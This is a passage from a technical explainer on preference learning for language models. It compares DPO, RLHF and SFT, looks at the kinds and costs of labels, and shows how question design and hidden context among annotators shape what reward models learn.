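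This may seem to conflict with the equivalence, since DPO's policy is also a scorer. The difference is that a policy has to assign probabilities one token at a time. To decide how likely the next token should be, it must in effect add up the value of every text that could follow. With $\beta = 1$ and no starting model, the best policy for a reward $r$ satisfies:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto \sum_{\text{texts beginning } y_{<t},\, y_t} e^{r(x, y)}$$

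The reward on the right may be a simple function, but the sum over continuations usually isn't. A reward model only has to learn $r$, and reinforcement learning can do the rest, whereas DPO has to learn the left-hand side from the comparisons.

Several results fit this account. For best-of-N selection, reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well as ones of the same size, which suggests that scoring summaries is fairly simple. The account also predicts that online training loses its advantage when scoring is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when ROUGE-L replaced the judge, because a scorer would then need to know the reference summary and could simply write it out. An extra pass of offline DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy still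 had room to improve.

The ROUGE-L result may only show that the reward model was a poor predictor, since it was given the post and the summary but not the reference on which the score depended. An inaccurate reward model would remove the advantage of online training under several of the rejected explanations too. The two-word test is cleaner, but GPT-4o wrote the summaries, labelled them and judged the results. The generation-verification explanation also predicts that online training's advantage should disappear with enough comparisons, but it did not shrink in the experiments. Swamy's team attribute this to a shortage of data. They present the generation-verification gap as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and do not claim to have ruled out contributions from the others. All the experiments were on summarisation.

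The equivalence also fails easily. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that when the reward model cannot represent the true reward and the policy cannot represent the optimal policy, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO, even if the two model classes match. Any of the three methods can perform best, depending on which model is limited and how. The researchers also construct a case in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a sparse reward, which supports the idea that a separate reward model saves data.

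### Lowering the probability of rejected answers

Online and offline DPO both lower the probability of rejected answers. A developer could instead discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the preferred ones, but the result would then depend only on how often each answer appears among the winners. In the example with three summaries, suppose that judges compare pairs of different summaries drawn from the starting model, which writes each as often as people do. SFT on the winners would train the model to write A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.21, 0.52 and 0.28. DPO on the same comparisons, with $\beta = 0.5$, would bring C to 0.66, and a smaller $\beta$ would bring it closer to 1. SFT gives C a lower probability because C appears in few comparisons, even though it wins most of those it appears in.

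*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they push down the probability of some answers, which it calls a negative gradient. DPO has a negative gradient but doesn't sample from the current policy. Standard reinforcement learning does both, since it samples from the current policy and lowers the probability of answers that score below average. SFT on preferred answers does neither. Repeatedly sampling from the policy and running SFT on the best samples uses the model's own answers but has no negative gradient.

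In small artificial problems and in language models trained with public preference data, methods with at least one of the two features generally beat methods with neither. The features helped in different ways, so combining them could improve results further. Both mattered most when the starting model rarely gave the best answers, as with C in the example. When the starting model already gave good answers often, SFT on preferred answers could be enough.

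Tajwar and colleagues explain this by how fast each method moves probability. Supervised training tries to raise the probability of every good answer at once, whereas the other methods can quickly concentrate it on a few. This explanation applies to training that stops before reaching its optimum, so it doesn't contradict the equivalence of DPO and RLHF. The negative gradient can't explain the gap that Swamy and colleagues found, because both of their methods used one. But it did matter in Xu and colleagues' translations out of English, where the comparisons would have seemed worthless if the preferred translations had been used only for SFT.

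### What a label contains and what it costs

A comparison with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome is predictable. When a model already correctly expects C to beat A 88% of the time, each new comparison of the two carries 0.53 bits on average. A full ranking of nine answers can carry more, up to 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880 possible orders.

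A reference answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ carries $-\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)$ bits of information, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave that answer. A 30-token summary carries 9.7 bits if the model gave each token a probability of 0.8, and 60 bits if it gave each a probability of 0.25. Most of those bits are about wording, such as the choice of "terrified" over "nervous", and may have no bearing on quality. The single bit in a comparison indicates which answer is better. However, only a reference answer can supply a fact or a format that the model would never have produced.

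References and comparisons differ less in price than in the information they provide. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and $0.67 for a human comparison. For maths problems, the paper used GPT-4o to produce labels, at $0.0023 for a reference and $0.0011 for a comparison. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, a human comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. These figures probably don't cover long answers from specialists, for which the price of writing would rise much faster than the price of judging.

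### Experiments with equal budgets

In more than 1,000 training runs, Raghavendra and colleagues divided fixed budgets of 100 to 20,000 labels between reference answers for SFT and comparisons for DPO. They started from base models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and grade-school maths. Both methods are in the left-hand column of the table, so the study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of the label type.

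With fewer than 1,000 labels, using only references worked best. As the number of labels grew beyond that, the best mix included a larger share of comparisons. In three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 labels, a quarter of them references, worked about as well as training on 20,000 labels, three quarters of them references.

Spending none of the budget on reference answers gave worse results, most of all in maths. The base model often answered maths problems with a single word or phrase. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it reasoned in steps more often but didn't learn the required format. Moving a tenth of the budget or less to references improved results on analytical benchmarks by 15 to 20%. This is consistent with the KL penalty, which makes it harder to raise the probability of rare answers, and lowering $\beta$ helped slightly. Training on references first had to make worked solutions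 likely before comparisons could teach the model to favour the better ones.

The team also simulated different prices for the two kinds of label. It was worth spending more of the money on references only when the budget was small or a reference cost much less than a comparison. However, equal numbers of the two labels contain different amounts of text, because each comparison comes with two answers. GPT-4o also produced some of the labels and judged two of the tasks.

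The exact split may not matter much. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with models of up to 14 billion parameters and included a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own samples. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best result, and splits that worked for small models usually worked for larger ones. But 10% is a generous margin. If the best split reaches 70% accuracy, one that reaches 63% also counts as near-optimal, and that difference could be larger than the whole gain from the comparisons. They also measured summarisation by ROUGE-L, which is a poor guide to what people prefer.

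*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) kept the type of label and the training method fixed and changed where the comparisons came from. Every model was trained with SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO. A human comparison was priced at $1.30, while a synthetic one, in which one language model wrote both answers and another chose between them, cost one or two cents. For helpfulness, $200 to $400 of synthetic comparisons brought models close to their best results. Human comparisons overtook synthetic ones only at $13,000, and for only two of the three base models. For summarisation, human comparisons never caught up. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best win rate was 72% with synthetic comparisons and 59% with human ones. Small numbers of human comparisons even made models worse. Training on 230 of them cut the win rate of Qwen 2.5 7B from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000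 to recover.

The human comparisons for summarisation came from Stiennon and colleagues, so Reddit users and models built in 2020 wrote the answers in them. A much newer model wrote the synthetic answers. Training began with SFT on the preferred answers, so each model imitated those texts before it learned anything from the choice between them. The results therefore don't show that language models are better judges than people.

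## How the choice of pairs and questions changes the label

In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the synthetic comparisons differed from the human ones in both the answers compared and the judge. A judge can choose only between the answers on offer, and the choice also depends on the question the judge is asked and the responses the judge is allowed to give. Two projects can therefore use the same prompts and judges and still train their models towards different targets.

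### An error in both answers

Suppose a museum announces that it will reopen on 12 June after roof repairs, with free entry for the first week. A model writes two summaries:

- E: "The museum reopens on 21 June, with free entry for the first week."
- F: "The museum reopens on 21 June, after roof repairs."

Both give the wrong date. Judges prefer E because free entry is more useful to know about. Suppose the reward model adds one number to a summary's score for a false date, another for mentioning free entry and another for mentioning the roof. The difference between the two scores is:

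$$r(E) - r(F) = (w_{\text{date}} + w_{\text{free}}) - (w_{\text{date}} + w_{\text{roof}}) = w_{\text{free}} - w_{\text{roof}}$$

If both answers in a pair contain the same false date, the score for that date cancels when the answers are compared, so more comparisons like this one would not change it. A judge who notices the error cannot penalise it by choosing either answer.

DPO also does not directly discourage an error that both summaries share. The two summaries are identical up to and including the wrong date, "21 June", so the probability of that opening cancels from the loss. If a developer adds a supervised term on the preferred answer, as Xu and colleagues did for translation, training raises the probability of the wrong date.

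A judge can penalise the error only by comparing E with a summary that doesn't contain it, such as G: "The museum reopens on 12 June." If judges prefer G to E, the reward model learns that a false date should lower the score more than a mention of free entry raises it.

### Where the second answer comes from

How often a pair contains such a contrast depends on where its answers come from. If a model gets the date wrong with probability $\epsilon$, exactly one of two independent samples has the wrong date with probability $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, whereas a sample differs from a correct reference on the date with probability $\epsilon$.

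| Summaries with the wrong date | Pairs of the model's samples that differ on the date | Pairs of a sample and a correct reference that differ on the date |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |

Pairing a reference answer with a model's answer helps most when the model nearly always gets the question wrong. But the two answers also differ in tone, length and vocabulary. If labellers consistently prefer the reference, the reward model may learn to favour its writer's style instead of factual accuracy. Two samples from one model are more alike in style, so the label is more likely to reflect content, but they can be so alike that the choice is mostly noise.

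A model's mistakes change during training, so old samples can stop being useful. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on 60,000 human choices between samples from the original model, and another on the same number of choices that included samples from the policy as it changed. Labelers preferred the second policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. People judged the new samples in this study, so the labels added information about what people prefer, whereas Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to label theirs. Ziegler and colleagues' two approaches did about equally well at continuing a story in a happy or descriptive style, which needed far fewer labels.

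These win rates are noisy. The policy trained on 60,000 choices beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts. Collecting labels continuously also made quality control harder, because the reward model might train on a careless labeler's choices before anyone noticed. Ziegler's team planned to collect future labels in batches.

A developer can also make the rejected answer by damaging the preferred one, as Xu and colleagues did when they scrambled translations. The table gives the average KIWI-XXL scores from that test.

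| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.50 | 82.66 |
| CPO with damaged copies as rejected translations | 82.18 | 83.13 |
| CPO with real translations as rejected translations | 82.43 | 85.74 |

For translation out of English, damaged copies produced only about 15% of the gain that real translations did. A damaged copy also shares any mistranslation in the translation it was made from, so training on the pair can't discourage that error. The model's own translations were especially useful in this direction, and results fell notably when the team removed them from the candidates. Removing GPT-4's translations did more harm to translation into English.

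Randomly damaged answers don't represent constructed pairs in general, because developers can choose a more realistic flaw. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a method for teaching a model to follow exact instructions. In his example, the full prompt is for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer generates the preferred answer from the full prompt and the rejected one from the prompt without the rule about the letter. The rejected poem is fluent but ignores the rule, a mistake that models do make. It was also the worse poem, so even this pair differs in more than the intended way.

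### The question that judges answer

Once a developer has chosen the pairs, the instructions tell labelers which differences should affect the label. Ziegler's team told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy in summaries, but did not mention copying. After reinforcement learning on 60,000 choices, their policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

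Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the policy learned to be accurate because the instructions rewarded it. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For a model fine-tuned on reference summaries, the figures were 8 and 19.

Labelers also preferred the copied text to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of articles. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked whether a summary was copied because this was quicker than checking its facts. They concluded that the labelers had not evaluated the kind of quality the project wanted. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time. Some of the labelers' choices may still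 have been sound, because the references were weak, as Stiennon and colleagues later found for news articles.

A model trained first on references and then on the same comparisons copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Labelers preferred the copying policy to this one for 80% of posts and 74% of articles, so training on references had made the model less likely to copy, even though the labelers would have rewarded copying.

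Stiennon and colleagues later used a more specific standard, judging a summary by how useful it is to a reader who cannot see the post. By that standard, a copied sentence wins only if it conveys the main points. They also changed the starting model and trained labelers more closely, so comparing the two projects can't isolate the effect of the question.

A made-up example shows how much the question put to raters could matter. A user asks which train to take to reach the city by 10 o'clock. The 7.45 arrives at 9.42. One answer is "Take the 7.45, which arrives at 9.40." The other is "Have a great trip! Trains leave every half hour and take about two hours."

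| Question | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | "Take the 7.45" | It names a train that arrives in time |
| Which is more accurate? | "Have a great trip!" | The first answer's arrival time is two minutes out |
| Which do you like? | "Have a great trip!" | It is friendlier |

If each of the three questions goes to a third of the judges, the friendly answer wins two thirds of the comparisons. The reward model then scores it $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 points, higher than the other answer, even though every judge asked about helpfulness would choose the other answer. A dataset that records only the winner and loser of each comparison doesn't show that this lead came from the mix of questions.

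Judges can also change their answers when they think a system will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which this happened. Some people overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they considered desirable.

### Judging an outcome or a decision

Even a simple question like "Which is better?" can be ambiguous when judges watch behaviour, because they can judge either what happened or whether the choices were good. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape.

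Most reward learning assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox's team propose that people prefer the clip with the lower regret, a measure of how far the choices fell short of the best available ones. If the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a clip is:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

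Here $r_t$ is the reward at each step, and $V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on. The values in this table are made up.

| Clip | Partial return | $V^*$ at the start | $V^*$ at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The car heading for the wall did better by partial return, but the other car did better by regret because its driver made the best of a bad situation. The two standards can also differ because of luck, as when someone wins the lottery after what was probably a bad decision to buy a ticket. Knox's team found that regret predicted people's choices in a simple grid game better than partial return did, and that training on the assumption that people choose by regret tended to produce better policies.

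The standards are the same when a judge compares two complete answers to one prompt and no conversation follows. They can differ in a longer conversation. When a user asks for a cheap laptop, a judge may prefer a reply that asks about the budget to one that recommends a laptop immediately, because the question should lead to a better recommendation later. In that case, the judge has already considered the rest of the conversation.

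*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when developers treat such judgments of decisions as rewards for outcomes. The learned scores then approximate the optimal advantage, which is the negative of the regret for a single action. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The mistake is therefore harmless if the advantages are exact, because a policy that maximises their sum still takes the best action each time.

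Learned scores are not exact, and comparisons between clips of equal length leave their zero point arbitrary. This matters for a policy trained to maximise its total score over a conversation, which gains by prolonging the conversation if the best reply at each turn scores 1 instead of 0, and by ending it early if the best reply scores −1.

The team tested this in 90 small simulated grid worlds, comparing policies that took the highest-scoring action each time with policies that maximised the sum of the scores. Only 75 of 1,080 runs showed a difference in performance, and 73 of those went in the direction predicted by whether the scores rewarded going round in circles. To reduce the error, the team added zero-reward steps after the end of a task to the comparisons, which moved the best action's score closer to 0 but did not remove the error completely.

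Chatbot training at the time avoided the problem by maximising the score of each reply separately. This is correct if the scores measure the quality of decisions, but short-sighted if they are rewards for outcomes, because it ignores later turns. The distinction would start to matter if developers used the same scores to plan over whole conversations.

### Changing the standard that people use

Developers might also try to influence which standard people apply. Hatgis-Kessell's team taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and then asked them to choose between two paths. When the screen showed each path's partial return or regret, their choices moved towards the measure shown, although nobody had told them to use it.

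This would not work in practice, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would not need to ask people. The researchers therefore trained groups of 10 people to calculate one of the two measures and then had them judge 50 pairs. Their choices fitted the measure they had learned better than an untrained group's did. When people judged a different game from the one they had trained on, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game tired the participants.

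Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one designed for a particular measure, also moved choices towards that measure. But the effect was statistically significant only for some measures and settings, so rewording the question is less dependable than training.

Labels that fit the assumed model better did not always produce a better reward function. The people trained on partial return made choices that matched it more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices led to comparatively poor behaviour. These experiments all used games on a grid, so we can't tell from them how large the effects would be for judgments of text.

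### Ties and ratings

A developer must also decide which ratings annotators can give. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators cannot choose a tie.

The scores depend on how a developer treats ties. Suppose 100 judges compare two answers, and 40 prefer the first, 10 prefer the second and 50 call it a tie. If the developer discards the ties, the first answer wins 80% of the remaining comparisons and leads by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 points. If each tie counts as half a win for both, the first answer wins 65% and leads by about 0.62 points.

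Developers can also collect ratings and convert them into comparisons, as Böhm and colleagues did. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether this gives the same labels as asking for a choice directly. They used Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to generate five answers to each of about 5,200 prompts. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs.

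The two kinds of label disagreed for 58% of the pairs that people judged and 59.4% of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. These figures can make the conflict look larger than it is, because they include pairs that tied under one method but had a winner under the other. Two unrelated methods would disagree 67% of the time if a tie, a win for the first answer and a win for the second were equally common. People gave full marks to a large share of the answers, which made ties likely, and the pairs with conflicting labels tended to be close in quality.

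But chance seems to be only part of the cause. In some of the conflicting cases, people gave higher ratings to answers with more information, but chose the more accurate answer when they compared two directly. Seeing both answers together may have made mistakes easier to spot.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several new answers. They measured how much this improved the win rate over the original model.

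| How people judged the results | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating answers | 5 points | 4 points |

Training on comparisons looked twice as good when people evaluated the results by comparing answers, but slightly worse when they rated the answers. The difference in the last row is only one point, but the large advantage in the row above it is gone. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

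Ratings were cheaper than comparisons. The team spent about $150 on 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 on 46,500 comparisons, requesting each comparison in both orders to detect a bias towards the answer shown first. Ratings of five answers also imply ten comparisons, although many may be ties.

### Choosing the best of several answers

When judges choose from more than two answers, developers often convert the result into pairs. Tang and Feng (2025) argue in *Beyond Pairwise* that this conversion distorts the judgment and discards information. For example, many academic projects score several answers and keep only the best and the worst.

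Their simplest alternative extends the Bradley-Terry model to a set of answers $S$:

$$P(y \text{ is best in } S) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Ziegler's team had already used this form for choices among four texts. If the four have equal scores, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being chosen. Recording the choice as three separate wins instead gives it a probability of 1 in 8 and doubles the update that raises the winner's score, although the judge made only one decision. A judge who names the best two in order provides more information, since there are 12 possible responses instead of 4.

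Tang and Feng also try a model that depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. For each rejected answer $y_i$, its loss adds a bounded term proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(y_i) - \hat r(y^+))$, where $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit score and $y^+$ is the preferred answer. If a rejected answer scores five points higher than the preferred one, DPO updates the policy with a weight of 0.99, while the new loss gives a weight of 0.007 before scaling. Labels that strongly contradict the policy therefore have little effect on training, which is useful if those labels are mistakes but harmful if the policy is wrong.

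Tang and Feng report that their methods outperformed competing methods on three open models. The order-based loss did well even with ordinary pairs, so some of the improvement probably comes from the loss rather than from richer labels.

### Using ratings and comparisons together

Ratings can supply the zero point that comparisons leave arbitrary. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score, $\theta_0$, marks the boundary between good and bad. In a simple version with thumbs up and thumbs down:

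$$P(\text{thumbs up for } y) = \sigma(r(y) - \theta_0)$$

Suppose that comparisons give summaries A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2. If $\theta_0$ is 3, they receive a thumbs up 5%, 12% and 27% of the time. If $\theta_0$ is −1, they receive one 73%, 88% and 95% of the time. The comparisons would look the same in both cases, but the ratings show whether even the best summary is good enough.

Ratings are less useful for separating excellent answers, which may all receive the maximum score. In simulations with a fixed labelling budget, Fageot's team found that combining ratings and comparisons could be more accurate than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.

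The method assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying scores. But some people in a study by Bansal and colleagues rewarded detail when they rated an answer and accuracy when they compared two. Combining such labels would average two different standards.

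## What happens to minority views and less common answers

People can also judge answers differently because they want different things. Suppose visitors ask a chatbot how to get from a station to a museum. Answer A describes a short route over a footbridge with steps, and answer B describes a step-free route that takes five minutes longer. 60% of the visitors want A and 40% want B.

If all of them write the answer they want, A makes up 60% of the references, and a model that imitates the references perfectly gives A 60% of the time. If they choose between the two answers instead, A wins 60% of comparisons. Its odds are 1.5 to 1, so a reward model scores it $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41 points, above B. Training then multiplies the ratio of A to B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, according to the formula for the optimal policy. The table assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often.

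| Training | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on what people write | 60% | 40% |
| RLHF or DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 40% |
| RLHF or DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 69% | 31% |
| RLHF or DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% | 2% |
| IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 73% | 27% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF almost eliminates B, although 40% of people want it. Whether this is a fault depends on why the judges disagreed. If they wanted different things, the model fails the people who wanted B. But if everyone wanted the quickest route and 40% misjudged which one it was, nearly always giving A would be right. The labels are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

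Suppose the minority cares ten times as much, because many of them can't climb steps. A is worth 1 point to each person who wants it, and B is worth 10. For every 100 visitors, always giving A produces a total benefit of 60, and always giving B produces 400. The imitator produces 196, and the policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ produces about 66. If people always choose the answer they prefer, their comparisons are the same as they would be if everyone cared equally.

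### Differences that the reward model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is, which instructions they followed or what day it was. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some lose information they need to afford college.

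The researchers prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. At the minimum of the loss, each answer $a$ then satisfies:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } c)$$

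The left side is the number of wins the scores predict, and the right side is the number the judges gave. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answer with more wins overall gets the higher score.

This can give a strange result even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers, here called P, Q and R.

| | P | Q | R |
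|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

P beats Q and R in 60% of comparisons each and has more than twice Q's average benefit. But Q beats R in 90% of comparisons, which lifts its average win rate above P's. The best-fitting scores are about 1.03 for P, 1.17 for Q and 0 for R. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting policy that gives each answer equally often, the trained policy gives Q about 81% of the time. Without the comparisons against R, it would have favoured P.

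Judges who understand this can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like P best claimed to prefer R to Q, Q's average win rate would fall to 0.40 and P would come first.

No training method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from preference comparisons. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The second answer has the higher average, at 1. If it were instead worth 1 to half the population and −3 to the other half, its average would be −1, and the first answer would be better. In both cases each answer wins half the comparisons, so no method can determine from them which answer is better on average.

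Hidden context is less harmful when it acts like the same random noise on every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking then follows average benefit. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because information about the grant matters far more to some students than anything else the chatbot might mention.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

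No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. All three answers have the same average win rate, so the reward model gives them equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning each comparison. Its loss is 0.69 per comparison, whereas a model that predicted the win rate for each pair directly would reach 0.64. Because the scores are equal, reinforcement learning doesn't change the proportions in which the policy produces the three answers.

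If the dataset contains no comparisons of A with C, the reward model fits the remaining pairs perfectly by ranking A first and C last, although most people prefer C to A. The training loss would not show the problem.

### How far the result can fall from average benefit

How consistently people choose can reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose each visitor to the museum chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who values A 1 point above B picks A 73% of the time, while someone who values B 10 points above A picks B almost every time. B then wins 56% of comparisons, so the minority's stronger feelings affect the labels. But the effect is limited, because B would still win only 56% if the minority valued it 100 points above A.

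Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit this ceiling can cost. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$. A larger $s$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. If each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

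$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 for $s = 1$ and 5 for $s = 10$. To see why, suppose $s = 10$ and 4.8% of people have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for the others. The majority's slight preference against the special answer exactly balances the minority's strong preference for it, so people split 50–50 on every pair of answers. The special answer's average utility is about 0.048, five times that of any other answer, but no method can tell from these comparisons which answer it is.

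RLHF can do worse than this bound. Its worst-case distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $s$ when there is no limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, and it can grow exponentially in $s$ when there is such a limit.

In a version of their example with $s = 10$, the starting model almost never gives the popular answer and gives two others, X and Y, equally often. One person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for X and 0 for the other two answers. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for the popular answer, 0.1 for Y and 0 for X. Judges almost always compare X and Y with the popular answer rather than with each other. X wins about 245 comparisons in a million and Y about 223, so the reward model scores X higher. The limit prevents the policy from switching to the popular answer, so it moves from Y to X, whose average utility is 1/500 of Y's.

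These are worst cases from hypothetical populations designed to produce them, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate $s$ for real annotators. But the mechanism also applies outside these cases. A reward model that can't fit every win rate fits the most frequently compared pairs best, and the policy may end up choosing between answers that judges rarely compared. Gölz and colleagues expect similar distortions on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank chatbots using the same model-fitting method.

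### What the remedies cost

Developers could ask people how much they value each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to these ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit. But the method requires people to use the rating scale in the same way, and it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

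Nash learning from human feedback needs only comparisons, and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whichever pairs the judges see. For a cycle with equal majorities it gives each answer a third of the time, and in the P, Q and R example it chooses P. But without a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, it always gives A in the 60/40 example, because A beats B. A guarantee about average benefit therefore doesn't ensure that a minority gets its preferred answer. Developers also have to solve a game between two policies, which is more complicated than maximising a fixed score.

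Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range can flag disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's public comparisons. Annotators had judged half of these for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, so the hidden context was which criterion they had used. The researchers then tested whether each reward model scored a safe answer above a harmful one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

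| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, trained on both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, trained on both, judged by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the bottom of its range roughly halved the rate for the standard model trained on both, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. This caution suits harmful answers, but it would penalise any answer that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs. The experiment tested only how reward models rank answers, not chatbots trained on their scores.

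Some methods try to separate groups of users with different preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that infers a hidden variable for each user, so that the model can adapt its answers to that user. A model giving directions could then send some visitors over a footbridge and others around it, but the developer needs evidence about each user's preferences.

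Identifying groups is harder when comparisons are anonymous. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. Telling these two populations apart requires more than one choice from the same person. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas with all six orders only a third do. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that identifying groups requires preferences over three answers, so annotators have to read more for each label.

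Even a developer who knows what each group wants has to weigh the groups against each other. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. In the 60/40 example, however, every mixture of A and B meets this condition.

### Whether to train on disputed comparisons

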